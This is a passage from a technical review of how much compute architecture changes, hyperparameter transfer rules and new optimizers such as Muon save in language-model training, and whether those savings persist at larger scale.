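Gundlach and colleagues tested these components in a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative and tried at least three learning rates for each version. Then they compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Change | Compute multiplier |
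|---|---|
| GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Sine-wave to rotary position encoding | 1.44 |
| Post- to pre-normalization, both with RMSNorm | 1.87 |
| Layer normalization to RMSNorm, both before the block | 1.09 |
| Best against worst of three learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

Earlier estimates of the gain from rotary encoding range from 10 to 70 percent, and Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain to depend on sequence length.

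To find out whether the gains change with scale, they also trained an older recipe at a range of sizes, reverting the activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule all at once. Its exponent was 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern transformer. By the formula for f(C), the modern recipe's multiplier therefore grows by about 10 percent with every tenfold increase in compute, compared with 90 percent for the transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

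That is close to constant within the experiment, but over the seven orders of magnitude between these small runs and the compute of 2023, it would double the multiplier. Imperfect tuning could also produce a gap this small. Gundlach and colleagues scaled up the components only as a bundle, so one component's growing gain could offset another's shrinking one, although they think it more likely that each gain is nearly constant.

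### Why the savings don't multiply

If the four changes worked independently, their combined multiplier would be the product of their separate multipliers, 3.55. The measured multiplier for all four together was only 1.33. Including the step from the LSTM to the older transformer raises the predicted gain to 21.7 and the measured gain to 7.9, but this comparison adds little evidence because the extra step multiplies both numbers by about 6.

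The shortfall may be smaller than it looks. The 1.33 is extrapolated from curves fitted to runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP or more, while a modern transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP. Individual training curves, which also supplied the multipliers for single components, give a multiplier of 2.7 for the bundle. On that measure, multiplying the separate gains overstates the total by a factor of 1.3.

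Gundlach and colleagues explain the overstatement with the analogy of a modern car with a Model T engine. The engine might perform worse there than in its original car, because the other parts don't suit it. Similarly, removing one component from a modern transformer leaves the remaining components less suited to each other.

Suppose two components halve the compute, but only in a model that has both. Removing either one doubles the compute needed, so one-at-a-time tests give each a multiplier of 2 and predict 4 for the pair. Removing both still only doubles it. Adding the components to an old model one at a time would mislead in the other direction, since the first would seem worthless until the second was there. (If two components solved the same problem, removing either would cost little, and one-at-a-time removal would understate their combined value.)

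### Tests at two model sizes

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* added changes to a baseline instead of removing them. The researchers used nanoGPT, a small open version of GPT-2, at two sizes, about 50 million and about 110 million parameters. They trained every version for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps each needed to match the baseline's final loss.

| Change | Multiplier, 50 million parameters | Multiplier, 110 million parameters |
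|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The gains nearly multiply. In the smaller model, the product of the first three is 3.65, and their measured combined gain is 3.48. FlashAttention computes ordinary attention in an order that suits the chip's memory, so it shouldn't affect the loss. Its multiplier of 1.06 therefore gives some idea of the noise.

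The researchers classify these three changes as compute-independent because they help even in small models. But the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and 50,000 steps cover only the early part of training, since the full-size nanoGPT takes about 600,000 steps to converge.

The paper classes the last two changes as compute-dependent. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention simplifies the keys and values. By the paper's multipliers, both hurt the smaller model and roughly matched the baseline in the larger one. But the published losses don't fit these multipliers. In the larger model, multi-query attention reached a loss of 3.535 and sparse attention 3.418, both below the baseline's 3.542. By the paper's definition, those losses should give multipliers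 above 1. Either way, both changes did better relative to the baseline in the larger model, but it is unclear whether they beat it.

Josephson uses multi-query attention as a main example of a change that small experiments undervalue. In an ordinary attention layer, each of several heads has its own queries, keys and values. Multi-query attention makes all heads share one set of keys and values, so the model has much less to store and read back while it generates text. In the original 2019 tests, translation quality and training time hardly changed, but the decoder, which generates the output, took 3.8 microseconds per token instead of 46.

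This benefit matters more as models get larger and texts get longer, but it lowers the cost of running models, not of training them. The training multiplier could stay near 1 at every scale and would not show why developers adopted the method.

### Gains that fail to carry over

A gain can also disappear for reasons unrelated to scale. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of proposed changes in one codebase and tested them against a transformer of 223 million parameters (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*). Most brought no meaningful improvement, though SwiGLU and RMSNorm were among the exceptions. Many of the other successful changes added parameters, slowed the model down, or had been developed in that same codebase.

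Coding errors probably don't explain the failures. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. The fixed hyperparameters may have hidden some gains. Every test also used about the same model size, so the results can't show whether any gain depends on scale.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 changes, most of them newer, and two model sizes. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two changes raised the average score on 12 benchmarks by more than chance could easily explain, given how many were tested. One of them, HybridNorm, uses pre-normalization for attention and post-normalization for the feed-forward block. At 3 billion parameters, all three HybridNorm runs failed within the first 3,500 of 44,000 steps.

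Seven other changes that had looked promising at 1.2 billion parameters still beat the baseline at 3 billion, though their ranking changed. Query-key normalization's advantage, for example, rose from 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points. But Zhao and colleagues trained only one baseline at the larger size, and all seven advantages may have grown because that run happened to perform poorly.

### Keeping large runs stable

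HybridNorm's runs diverged, meaning that training broke down and did not recover. One common cause of divergence is very large attention scores. The score for a pair of tokens, called an attention logit, is the product of a query and a key, so if both grow tenfold, the score grows a hundredfold. When scores get very large, the softmax puts nearly all the weight on a single token, and the layer can no longer combine information from several. Query-key normalization (QK-norm) prevents this by rescaling queries and keys to a standard size before computing the score.

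A second problem arises in the last layer, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score y and turns the scores into probabilities e^y/Z, where Z is the sum of e^y over the vocabulary. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the scores can drift without affecting the ordinary loss. The z-loss is a small penalty, typically 0.0001 × (log Z)², that keeps Z close to 1.

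Initialization sets the random weights a model has when training begins. A wide layer adds up more products than a narrow one, so developers make its starting weights smaller, in proportion to 1/√width, to keep its output the same size. This can't stop the weights from growing during training.

These failures are expensive to study if they appear only in large models. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues reproduced them in small models by raising the learning rate (*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, 2023). Without QK-norm, larger models diverged at lower learning rates, so a small model at a high rate can fail in the same way as a large model at an ordinary rate. With QK-norm, a model of 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at a rate of 0.3, a thousand times the rate that Zhao and colleagues used for models of that size.

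Wortsman and colleagues also predicted that a larger model would diverge. They recorded the largest attention logit early in training and noticed that every run with a value above 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to the smaller models, and it indicated that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained that model without QK-norm, and it diverged.

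The same approach revealed a problem with AdamW's epsilon, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. As the models grew, the gradients, which the optimizer uses to update each parameter, shrank to about the size of epsilon, making the updates too small. Reducing epsilon from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ lowered the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a high learning rate. The problem was much less visible in smaller models, so an ablation on them could easily have missed the benefit.

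QK-norm is now common practice, according to *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026), but newer experiments show that both QK-norm and the use of large logits as a warning sign have limits. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), 540-million-parameter models trained with high learning rates were at risk of diverging once their largest logit passed 4,000. Runs on very noisy data diverged without reaching that level, so monitoring the logits would not have warned of the divergence.

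QK-norm often includes learned scaling factors, which can themselves grow too large. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), which describes a model for data in tables, reports this problem in longer runs and larger models, and removes the factors. QK-norm may also slow learning. In *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability* (2025), it stabilized training on long texts where the z-loss failed, but after 25,000 steps the model with QK-norm had a training loss of 3.16, against 2.77 for a model that instead had extra attention heads for nearby tokens. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) proposes limiting changes in the logits through separate learning rates for different parameters, as another alternative to QK-norm.

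### Where to put normalization

Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-normalization. An influential 2019 study found it better in most settings, but found post-normalization better for translation with plenty of data. The advantage of pre-normalization is clearest in deep models, which take a lot of compute to test.

In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues recovered the answer from models with 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters. They chose hyperparameters and network shapes at random, testing 128 combinations per size for pre-normalization and about 510 for post-normalization at the two smaller sizes. By their estimates, the whole search took about as much compute as four or five runs of a billion-parameter model.

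Post-normalization was harder to tune than pre-normalization at every model size. Even at the largest size, many of its runs ended at a clearly worse loss than the best ones. When Lourie and colleagues compared the best runs, pre-normalization improved faster as the models grew.

If both designs have the same loss floor, the advantage of pre-normalization keeps growing with compute beyond the tested sizes. If each has its own floor, the fitted curves cross and post-normalization eventually reaches a lower loss. Lourie and colleagues give the crossing little weight because their estimates of the floor varied widely from one sample of small runs to another. The fit for post-normalization was also worse, and more tuning might have changed it.

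Normalization placement may well be an exception among the small refinements, with a gain that grows with scale. This seems to conflict with the nearly constant gain that Gundlach and colleagues found for a bundle that includes normalization placement, but their models had at most 29 million parameters. The modern recipe's slightly larger exponent also suggests a growing gain. HybridNorm's failure at 3 billion parameters is consistent with this too, since half of its normalization comes after the block.

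### When the old method diverges

If an old method diverges at some scale, the new method's multiplier is undefined there, because the diverged run never reaches the new method's loss. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules make training more reliable in ways their multipliers leave out.

Researchers can still get a finite multiplier, but its size depends on how they make the comparison possible. If they lower the old method's learning rate until it trains, the multiplier measures how much the lower rate slows learning, and a more thorough search for settings would shrink it. They can also compare the methods at a higher loss that both can reach. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* does this for changes that never match the baseline, but it leaves out the scale at which one method fails.

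Failed runs also use compute. If half of all runs diverge near the end and the developer starts again from scratch each time, a successful model takes twice the compute on average, even though the successful runs are no less efficient. Restarting from a saved checkpoint would use less compute, so this multiplier would depend on the developer's procedures as well as the method.

Wortsman and colleagues use a different measure, learning-rate sensitivity. They train a model at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and average how far each final loss is above the best one, giving diverged runs the loss of an untrained model. Suppose an untrained model has a loss of 10.4, five runs reach a loss of 3 and two diverge. The sensitivity is then 2 × (10.4 − 3) / 7, or about 2.1.

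Sensitivity increased with model size in their experiments, even with QK-norm. Lourie and colleagues found that larger models are easier to tune, but they measured how many random settings come close to the best loss, not how badly the worst settings fail.

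## Hyperparameter tuning: how unequal settings imitate scale dependence

The best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. In a test reported in *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the best rate for a simple image classifier changed about tenfold as its layers grew from 256 to 8,192 units wide. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results in the widest, or made its training diverge.

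The best batch size and weight decay (a setting that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step) also change with scale. If researchers retune one method but not the other as the models grow, the measured multiplier changes with scale even when the true one is constant.

### A numerical example

Suppose that a badly chosen learning rate η raises the reducible loss by a percentage that depends on its distance from the best rate η*:

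L − E = A C^(−α) × (1 + k x²), with x = log₂(η/η*)

Lourie and colleagues use a similar formula to describe how settings affect the loss. With k = 0.01, a learning rate that is wrong by a factor of 2 raises the reducible loss by 1 percent, and a factor of 4 raises it by 4 percent. A well-tuned run could reach the same loss with (1 + kx²)^(1/α) times less compute, where x is the error in the learning rate, measured in doublings, and α is the exponent of the power law by which reducible loss falls with compute.

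Suppose that a new method truly cuts compute by a factor of 1.2 at every scale, that α is 0.093 for both methods, and that the best learning rate halves with every tenfold increase in compute. Researchers tune both methods at 10¹⁸ FLOP, then retune only one.

| Budget of the method that keeps its old rate (FLOP) | Its learning rate | Multiplier if the old method keeps its rate | Multiplier if the new method keeps its rate |
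|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | correct | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2 times too high | 1.34 | 1.08 |
| 10²⁰ | 4 times too high | 1.83 | 0.79 |
| 10²¹ | 8 times too high | 3.03 | 0.48 |

The same constant gain can therefore seem to grow quickly or to turn into a loss. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* reports a real case like the last column, in which three newer optimizers, under the wrong scaling rule, lost their advantage over AdamW as model size increased.

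The shape of the trend can help distinguish a real difference in exponents from an effect of unequal tuning. A real difference changes the multiplier by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, but in the third column that factor grows from 1.11 to 1.37 to 1.66. With only three or four noisy measurements, though, the two patterns would be hard to tell apart. The quadratic also holds only near the best rate, and a run at eight times that rate might diverge.

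### How many settings to try

Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning a scaling law needs. They trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters and drew seven settings at random for each run, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They fitted the law to the best runs at 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on the larger models.

No scaling law was visible with 4 or 16 hyperparameter settings per model size. With 64, the law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and only with 256 was it accurate. Other choices mattered much less. For example, the law was recognizable whichever way parameters were counted.

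Small models need this much searching because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Part of this rise may come from the fixed threshold, since a larger model has less reducible loss and the same percentage error adds fewer bits to its loss.

The threshold is also loose for measuring compute multipliers, because a setting that counts as near the best can still hide a multiplier of 3. At about four characters per token, 0.1 bits per character adds about 0.28 nats to the loss per token. If a 10¹⁷ FLOP run has that much excess loss, a well-tuned run could match it with less than a third of the compute, based on the transformer curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted.

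There is a second reason why tuning gets easier. Lourie and colleagues estimate an effective number of hyperparameters, γ, which counts the independent directions in which changing the settings affects the loss. If only the product of two settings matters, for example, they count as one. This number fell to about one as the models grew. After M random tries, the expected gap between the best run and the true optimum shrinks roughly as

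M^(−2/γ)

If 100 tries are enough when γ is 2, about 14 give the same accuracy when γ is 1, and about 860 when γ is 3.

The models that need the most tries also use the least compute per run. When training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size, so one run at 134 million parameters takes as much compute as about 1,000 runs at 4 million. Trying 256 settings at the smallest size therefore takes about a quarter of the compute of the single larger run.

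The best split also depends on how much an error at each size affects the prediction. Lourie and colleagues consider a straight line on logarithmic axes, fitted to four evenly spaced sizes and extended one step further. An error at the largest size shifts the prediction by the same amount, while an error at the second-smallest has almost no effect. If each size takes four times as much compute per run as the one before, the largest should get about 20 percent fewer runs than the next largest but about three times as much compute in total. The smallest should get the most runs. Lourie and colleagues have not yet tried this plan, and its derivation ignores random variation between runs.

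Too little tuning at small scale also biases the comparison, because it raises the losses of the smallest models most and makes the fitted curve too steep. If a new method is harder to tune than the old one, giving both the same small number of tries can make the new method's multiplier seem to grow with scale.

### A worked case: scaled weight decay

Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, retested scaled weight decay, a reported improvement to Muon, which is a newer alternative to AdamW. Ordinary weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. The scaled version also multiplies λ by the ratio of η to its peak value, so decay weakens faster towards the end of training.

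Xin first trained small mixture-of-experts models with the same learning rate and the same product ηλ for both versions. At the smallest size, scaled decay was ahead by 0.035 bits per byte of text, a compute multiplier of 1.52. After Xin tuned both settings for each version, the gap fell to 0.0026 and the multiplier to 1.03.

The shared setting had too much weight decay for both versions. Ordinary decay worked best at 0.19 times the shared product, and scaled decay at 0.27 times. Over a whole run, scaled decay applies about 27 percent less decay for the same λ, so it was closer to its optimum. Most of its apparent advantage came from reducing the excess decay, which lowering λ would also have done.

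Xin then repeated the comparison at two larger sizes, tuning only the product.

| Active parameters | Gap at shared settings (bits per byte) | Gap after tuning | Share that survives | Best product, ordinary decay | Best product, scaled decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% | 0.33 | 0.63 |

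The tuned gap grew while the untuned gap shrank, so a comparison using only the shared settings would have got the direction of the trend wrong. The share of the untuned gap that remained after tuning doubled, about equally because the tuned gap grew by 43 percent and because the tuning error shrank as both optima moved closer to the shared setting.

The evidence that the real gap grows is weak. The largest model had only 15 million active parameters, and Xin used a single random seed at the two larger sizes. The growth of 0.0015 is about twice the variation between seeds. At the smallest size, also tuning the learning rate reduced the gap by a further 0.0010, but Xin did not do this for the larger models. Some of the best products also lay outside the range of values Xin tested. The evidence that most of the gain disappears is much stronger, because Xin confirmed it with four pairs of runs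 at the smallest size.

### Why the learning rate should fall with width

A full hyperparameter search takes too much compute for a large model, so developers tune a small model and use a rule to adapt its settings to the large one. The best-known rule is the maximal update parametrization, or μP. It requires every training step to change each layer's output by about the same amount, however wide the layer is.

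Consider one unit that adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Adam rescales each gradient, so one step changes every weight by about η, whatever the gradient's size. The gradient for weight wᵢ is proportional to its input xᵢ, so the sign of each change follows the sign of the input. When the model sees the same or a similar input again, the n changes all push the output in the same direction and add up to

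Δy ≈ η × n × (typical size of an input)

With input values of about 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, one step changes the output by about 0.26 if the layer has 256 inputs, but by about 4.1 if it has 4,096. To keep the change constant, the learning rate must be inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so the wider layer needs a rate of 0.0000625.

As a network's width n grows, its initial weights need to shrink only as 1/√n, because they are random and their contributions partly cancel. For plain gradient descent, the gradients of the hidden layers already shrink as 1/n, so the learning rate can stay the same. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best learning rate for gradient descent then carries over from narrow to wide networks.

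The rule also differs between layers. The embedding table looks up one row per token instead of adding up n inputs, so its learning rate should not fall with width. Yang and colleagues note that if developers lower one shared rate as a model gets wider, the embeddings hardly learn. They also changed how their transformers scale the output layer and the attention scores.

In their largest test, Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The search took 7 percent as much compute as the full training run. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original GPT-3 settings. But the rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention and lower numerical precision, so better settings may explain only part of the difference.

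### Where the width rule breaks

The derivation assumes that the changes to a layer's weights line up with its inputs. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that in language models this holds only briefly at the start of training. Each batch contained about a million tokens, while the layers had at most about 6,000 inputs. With so many more tokens than inputs, one token's effect on its own output is small compared with the combined interference from all the others, and the extra effect of the weight changes in wide layers disappears.

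After that point, wide and narrow networks should change their weights by the same proportion at each step. With AdamW, the weights eventually settle at a size where growth from the updates balances shrinkage from the decay. The proportional change per step is then

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ ∝ √(ηλ)

μP divides the learning rate η by 16 when a network is made 16 times wider. If the weight decay λ stays the same, the proportional change in the weights at each step falls to a quarter, which is too small. Kosson and colleagues got good transfer when they multiplied λ by 16, which keeps ηλ constant. In their view, lowering the learning rate with width then acts mainly as a longer warm-up. They could sometimes replace the lower learning rate with an exponential warm-up, but extending a linear warm-up to half the run did not work.

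A constant product may not be right when larger models also train for longer. At a fixed depth, the number of parameters grows with the square of the width, and under the Chinchilla rule the number of tokens does too. If the batch size stays the same, the number of steps grows at the same rate, and a constant product makes the total decay over the run grow with it. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) finds that the best learning rate then drifts downwards, and that making the product proportional to 1/width² mostly removes the drift. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* instead finds 1/width to be nearly optimal. For a model 16 times wider, the two rules differ by a factor of 16.

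Yang and colleagues warned that weight decay and dropout do not transfer, because the right amount depends on the data as well as the model. They also found that the small model must be wide enough and trained for long enough, for example with a width of 256 and 5,000 training steps. A new architecture may need its own version of the rule. According to *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026), the best learning rate does not transfer in nGPT, a normalized variant of the transformer, until researchers change how its settings scale.

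### Rules for depth

Larger models usually have more layers too. Because the outputs of a transformer's blocks add up, doubling the number of blocks can double how much a training step changes the final result. Depth rules therefore multiply each block's output by L^(−α), where L is the number of layers and α is between 0.5 and 1. This α is not the scaling exponent.

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue for α = 1 in *Don't be lazy* and call the resulting rules CompleteP. Suppose a block multiplies its input by two weights, W₁ and W₂. To keep each block's contribution to a step at about 1/L, each weight must change by about L^(α−1). The joint effect of changing both weights, relative to changing them one at a time, is then also about L^(α−1). At α = 0.5 and 100 layers, this joint effect is only a tenth of its size in a single layer, so a deep network learns almost as if its blocks were linear.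 At α = 1 the joint effect doesn't shrink with depth, and small and large models learn in the same way.

In tests on models with 2 to 128 layers, the best learning rate stayed the same across depths only with α = 1. In models with 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, CompleteP used less compute than μP, which has no depth rule. It saved 11.8 percent at the best shape, which has 32 layers, and 34.4 percent in a very thin model with 179 layers. These savings correspond to multipliers of about 1.13 and 1.52.

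Comparing models of different shapes is unfair to deep ones without a good rule for adjusting hyperparameters with depth. Dey and colleagues say this problem misled McLeish and colleagues, whose Gemstones experiment favoured shallower models.

The theory behind CompleteP assumes that every model trains on the same number of tokens. When Dey and colleagues increased the number of tokens in proportion to model size and tuned the batch size and weight decay, the learning rate mattered much less, although CompleteP still gave the lowest loss. Earlier work had concluded that settings cannot transfer across depth at any α, and researchers still disagree about whether they can.

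### Fitted laws for the settings

Developers can also measure how the best settings move. They search at several small sizes and fit a power law such as

η* = k × N^(−a) × D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and k, a and b come from the fit. They can do the same for batch size and for the product ηλ. Dey and colleagues, for example, set their batch sizes by a power law in compute. Unlike μP, a fitted law can include the effect of longer training directly, but it is only as good as the searches behind it.

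Such laws failed in Xin's experiment. The shared setting came from a law that Microsoft had fitted for its MAI-Base-2 model, and the product it gave was five times too high for ordinary decay at the smallest size. Xin also fitted a new law to the two smaller sizes and used it to predict the best product at the largest size. The predictions were too high by a factor of 1.3 for ordinary decay and 1.5 for scaled decay.

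These errors matter most when they affect only one method. If both methods used the predicted product, the gap between them at the largest size would be 0.0045 bits per byte, close to the tuned gap of 0.0051. The gap would be 0.0065 if only ordinary decay used the predicted product, and 0.0031 if only scaled decay did. Each method also needs its own law for predicting the product, because the best product rose by a factor of 1.7 for ordinary decay and 2.3 for scaled decay over the same range of sizes.

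Lourie and colleagues tried to model the effect of all their settings across model sizes. Letting the best settings change with scale reduced the squared error at 268 million parameters by about a third, compared with keeping them fixed. But none of their models described the losses well, and the models' ranking depended on details of the fitting. The researchers recommend searching for the best settings separately at each small size.

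### What a fair comparison should report

Readers can judge whether tuning explains a trend only if researchers publish the settings they used for both methods at every size, the range of values they searched, the number of settings they tried, and the rule they used to adjust the settings for larger sizes. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, as it does for some of Xin's larger models, the range was too narrow.

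At the largest size, where a full search takes too much compute, researchers can still run each method at half and double its chosen learning rate. In the numerical example, the untuned method's rate at 10²⁰ FLOP is four times the optimum. Halving it would cut the excess in reducible loss from 4 percent to 1 percent, so one extra run would expose the problem. Researchers also need to repeat runs with different seeds when the gap is as small as Xin's.

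Ranganath (2026) adds in *Navigating LLM Valley* that a comparison of optimizers should cover training time, memory use and communication between chips as well as loss per token. An optimizer that reduces loss more per token may take longer per step.

Tuning also uses compute. The search by Yang and colleagues used 7 percent of the final run's compute, while a multiplier of 1.03 saves only about 3 percent. A gain that small is worthwhile only if the new method needs little extra tuning, or if developers can reuse its settings in many runs.

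## Muon and other new optimizers: do their speed-ups shrink?

AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and inventors of newer ones have often claimed that theirs need only half the compute. Muon, introduced in 2024, is the best-studied alternative. Estimates of its compute multiplier over AdamW range from about 1.1 to 2, and researchers disagree about whether the multiplier falls as models grow.

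### What the optimizers do to a gradient

The gradient shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. AdamW handles every parameter w separately. It keeps a running average m of the parameter's recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the update is

w ← w − η (m/√v + λw)

where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Because of the division by √v, a parameter with a steady gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a steady gradient of 10.

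Most of a transformer's parameters belong to matrices, and AdamW ignores that structure. The gradient of a matrix can be split into independent directions, each linking a pattern in the layer's input to a pattern in its output. Each direction has a strength, called a singular value. Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix M and writes it as M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths and U and V hold the patterns. It then sets every strength to 1:

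W ← W − η (UVᵀ + λW)

A few strong directions would otherwise dominate the update. With Muon, the weak ones get an equally large step.

An exact split would be slow, so Muon uses an approximation called Newton–Schulz iteration. It scales M down to a matrix X whose strengths are at most 1, then repeats this step five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

Strengths of 0.1 and 0.01 both end up near 0.7, which is close enough in practice. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) tried ten repetitions and got a more accurate result but not a better model.

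Shampoo, an older method, keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, where G is the gradient matrix, and uses them to even out the strengths. Without the averaging, its update reduces to UVᵀ, the same as Muon's. SOAP uses Shampoo's averages to find the main directions and then runs Adam along them. In a typical setup with Muon, AdamW still trains the embedding table, the output layer and the normalization layers.

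### Conflicting measurements

Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found that Muon's original version lost its advantage as they trained larger models on more text. Some weights grew too large for the chips' number format to represent precisely. Adding weight decay fixed this in a model with 800 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. They also rescaled Muon's updates to the typical size of AdamW's, so that Muon could reuse AdamW's learning rate and weight decay. In their scaling experiments, Muon then matched AdamW with about 52 percent of the compute, a multiplier of 1.9.

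Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) found much smaller speed-ups in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers, tuning each separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept the new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change helped. They did this for models with 130 million to 520 million parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of 20 tokens per parameter. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, they mostly predicted the settings from the smaller models.

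The table gives Muon's lead in loss. The last column reads the multiplier off AdamW's losses at the same model size.

| Parameters | Muon's lead, 20 tokens per parameter | Muon's lead, 160 tokens per parameter | Multiplier, 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 0.065 | 0.022 | 1.4 |
| 300 million | 0.040 | 0.011 | 1.3 |
| 520 million | 0.037 | 0.013 | 1.3 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.019 | 0.004 | 1.2 |

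At 1.2 billion parameters and 160 tokens per parameter, the multiplier was about 1.1, and Muon's average score on ten benchmarks was no better than AdamW's (66.98 against 67.15). NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW that doesn't use matrices, came within 0.001 of Muon's loss.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, by Qiu, Chen and colleagues, used the same model shapes as Wen and colleagues but found a steady multiplier of about 1.4 for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues tuned each optimizer at the smallest size, then adjusted its settings for larger models using transfer rules derived for that optimizer. When they kept the learning rate and weight decay constant, the gain quickly disappeared. Even with a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's multiplier fell below 1.1 at the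 largest size.

In a 2025 benchmark, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi also found that the gains of matrix-based optimizers shrink with scale. Two refinements of AdamW, AdEMAMix and Mars, beat Muon in their results. Their most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of 100,000 tokens or fewer, and Wen and colleagues suspect that this favoured the AdamW variants, which are good at averaging out noise. For the larger models, with up to 720 million parameters, Semenov and colleagues reused learning rates from smaller ones, but Wen and colleagues found that much higher rates worked better.

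### Why the 1.2-billion-parameter result is uncertain

The case for a shrinking gain depends heavily on the largest models in the study by Wen and colleagues, where the differences in loss are tiny. At 160 tokens per parameter, Muon's lead in loss was 0.004. An error of 0.003 in either loss would change the multiplier by about 7 percent, so the true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.2.

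Wen and colleagues also tuned AdamW more thoroughly than Muon at that size. They ran a full search for AdamW at 20 tokens per parameter, but tried only two learning rates for Muon, the second of which lowered its loss by 0.005. Doubling AdamW's weight decay from 0.1 to 0.2 improved its loss by 0.011, but they left Muon's weight decay at 0.1. They had concluded that it didn't need retuning with scale because one value came within 0.0064 of the best loss in all their smaller tests, but that tolerance is larger than Muon's whole lead in the longest run.

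Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that this matters. Their transfer rule makes ηλ inversely proportional to a model's width. AdamW's best learning rate already falls with width, so a constant λ works well. In their version of Muon, the best rate for the hidden layers doesn't fall, so a constant λ gives wide models too much decay. They also tried halving and doubling the transferred settings in the larger models, and no change lowered the loss.

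AdamW and Muon also need different rules for scaling the learning rate with model size. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* found that the best rate scales as the number of parameters to the power of −0.52 for AdamW and about −0.42 for Muon. If researchers used AdamW's rule for both, Muon's rate would be too low by a factor of about 1.6 after a hundredfold increase in parameters.

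### Does Muon fall behind at 7 billion parameters?

Wen and colleagues fitted a scaling law to each optimizer's 16 runs:

AdamW: L = 1.7324 + 21.43 / N^0.1555 + 276.4 / D^0.2804

Muon: L = 1.8063 + 32.75 / N^0.1864 + 59.02 / D^0.2074

For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens, the laws give 2.571 for AdamW and 2.573 for Muon. Wen and colleagues therefore predict that Muon will be slightly worse at that size. The laws put the crossover at about 5 billion parameters.

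The predicted difference of 0.002 at 7 billion parameters is smaller than the typical error of either fit (0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon). For Muon's longest 1.2-billion-parameter run, the Muon fit gives a loss of 2.741, but the measured loss was 2.748. That error is three times the predicted difference, even though the run was included in the data used for the fit.

The laws also have different loss floors, although both optimizers trained the same models on the same text. Muon's floor is 0.074 higher, so under these laws AdamW must eventually reach a lower loss. The data don't establish this difference, because every measured loss is far above both floors and a fit to only 16 points can hardly distinguish a higher floor from a shallower curve. If the 7-billion-parameter model trains on eight times as much text, the prediction also reverses, with Muon's loss 0.007 lower under the same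 laws.

### What the largest Muon models show

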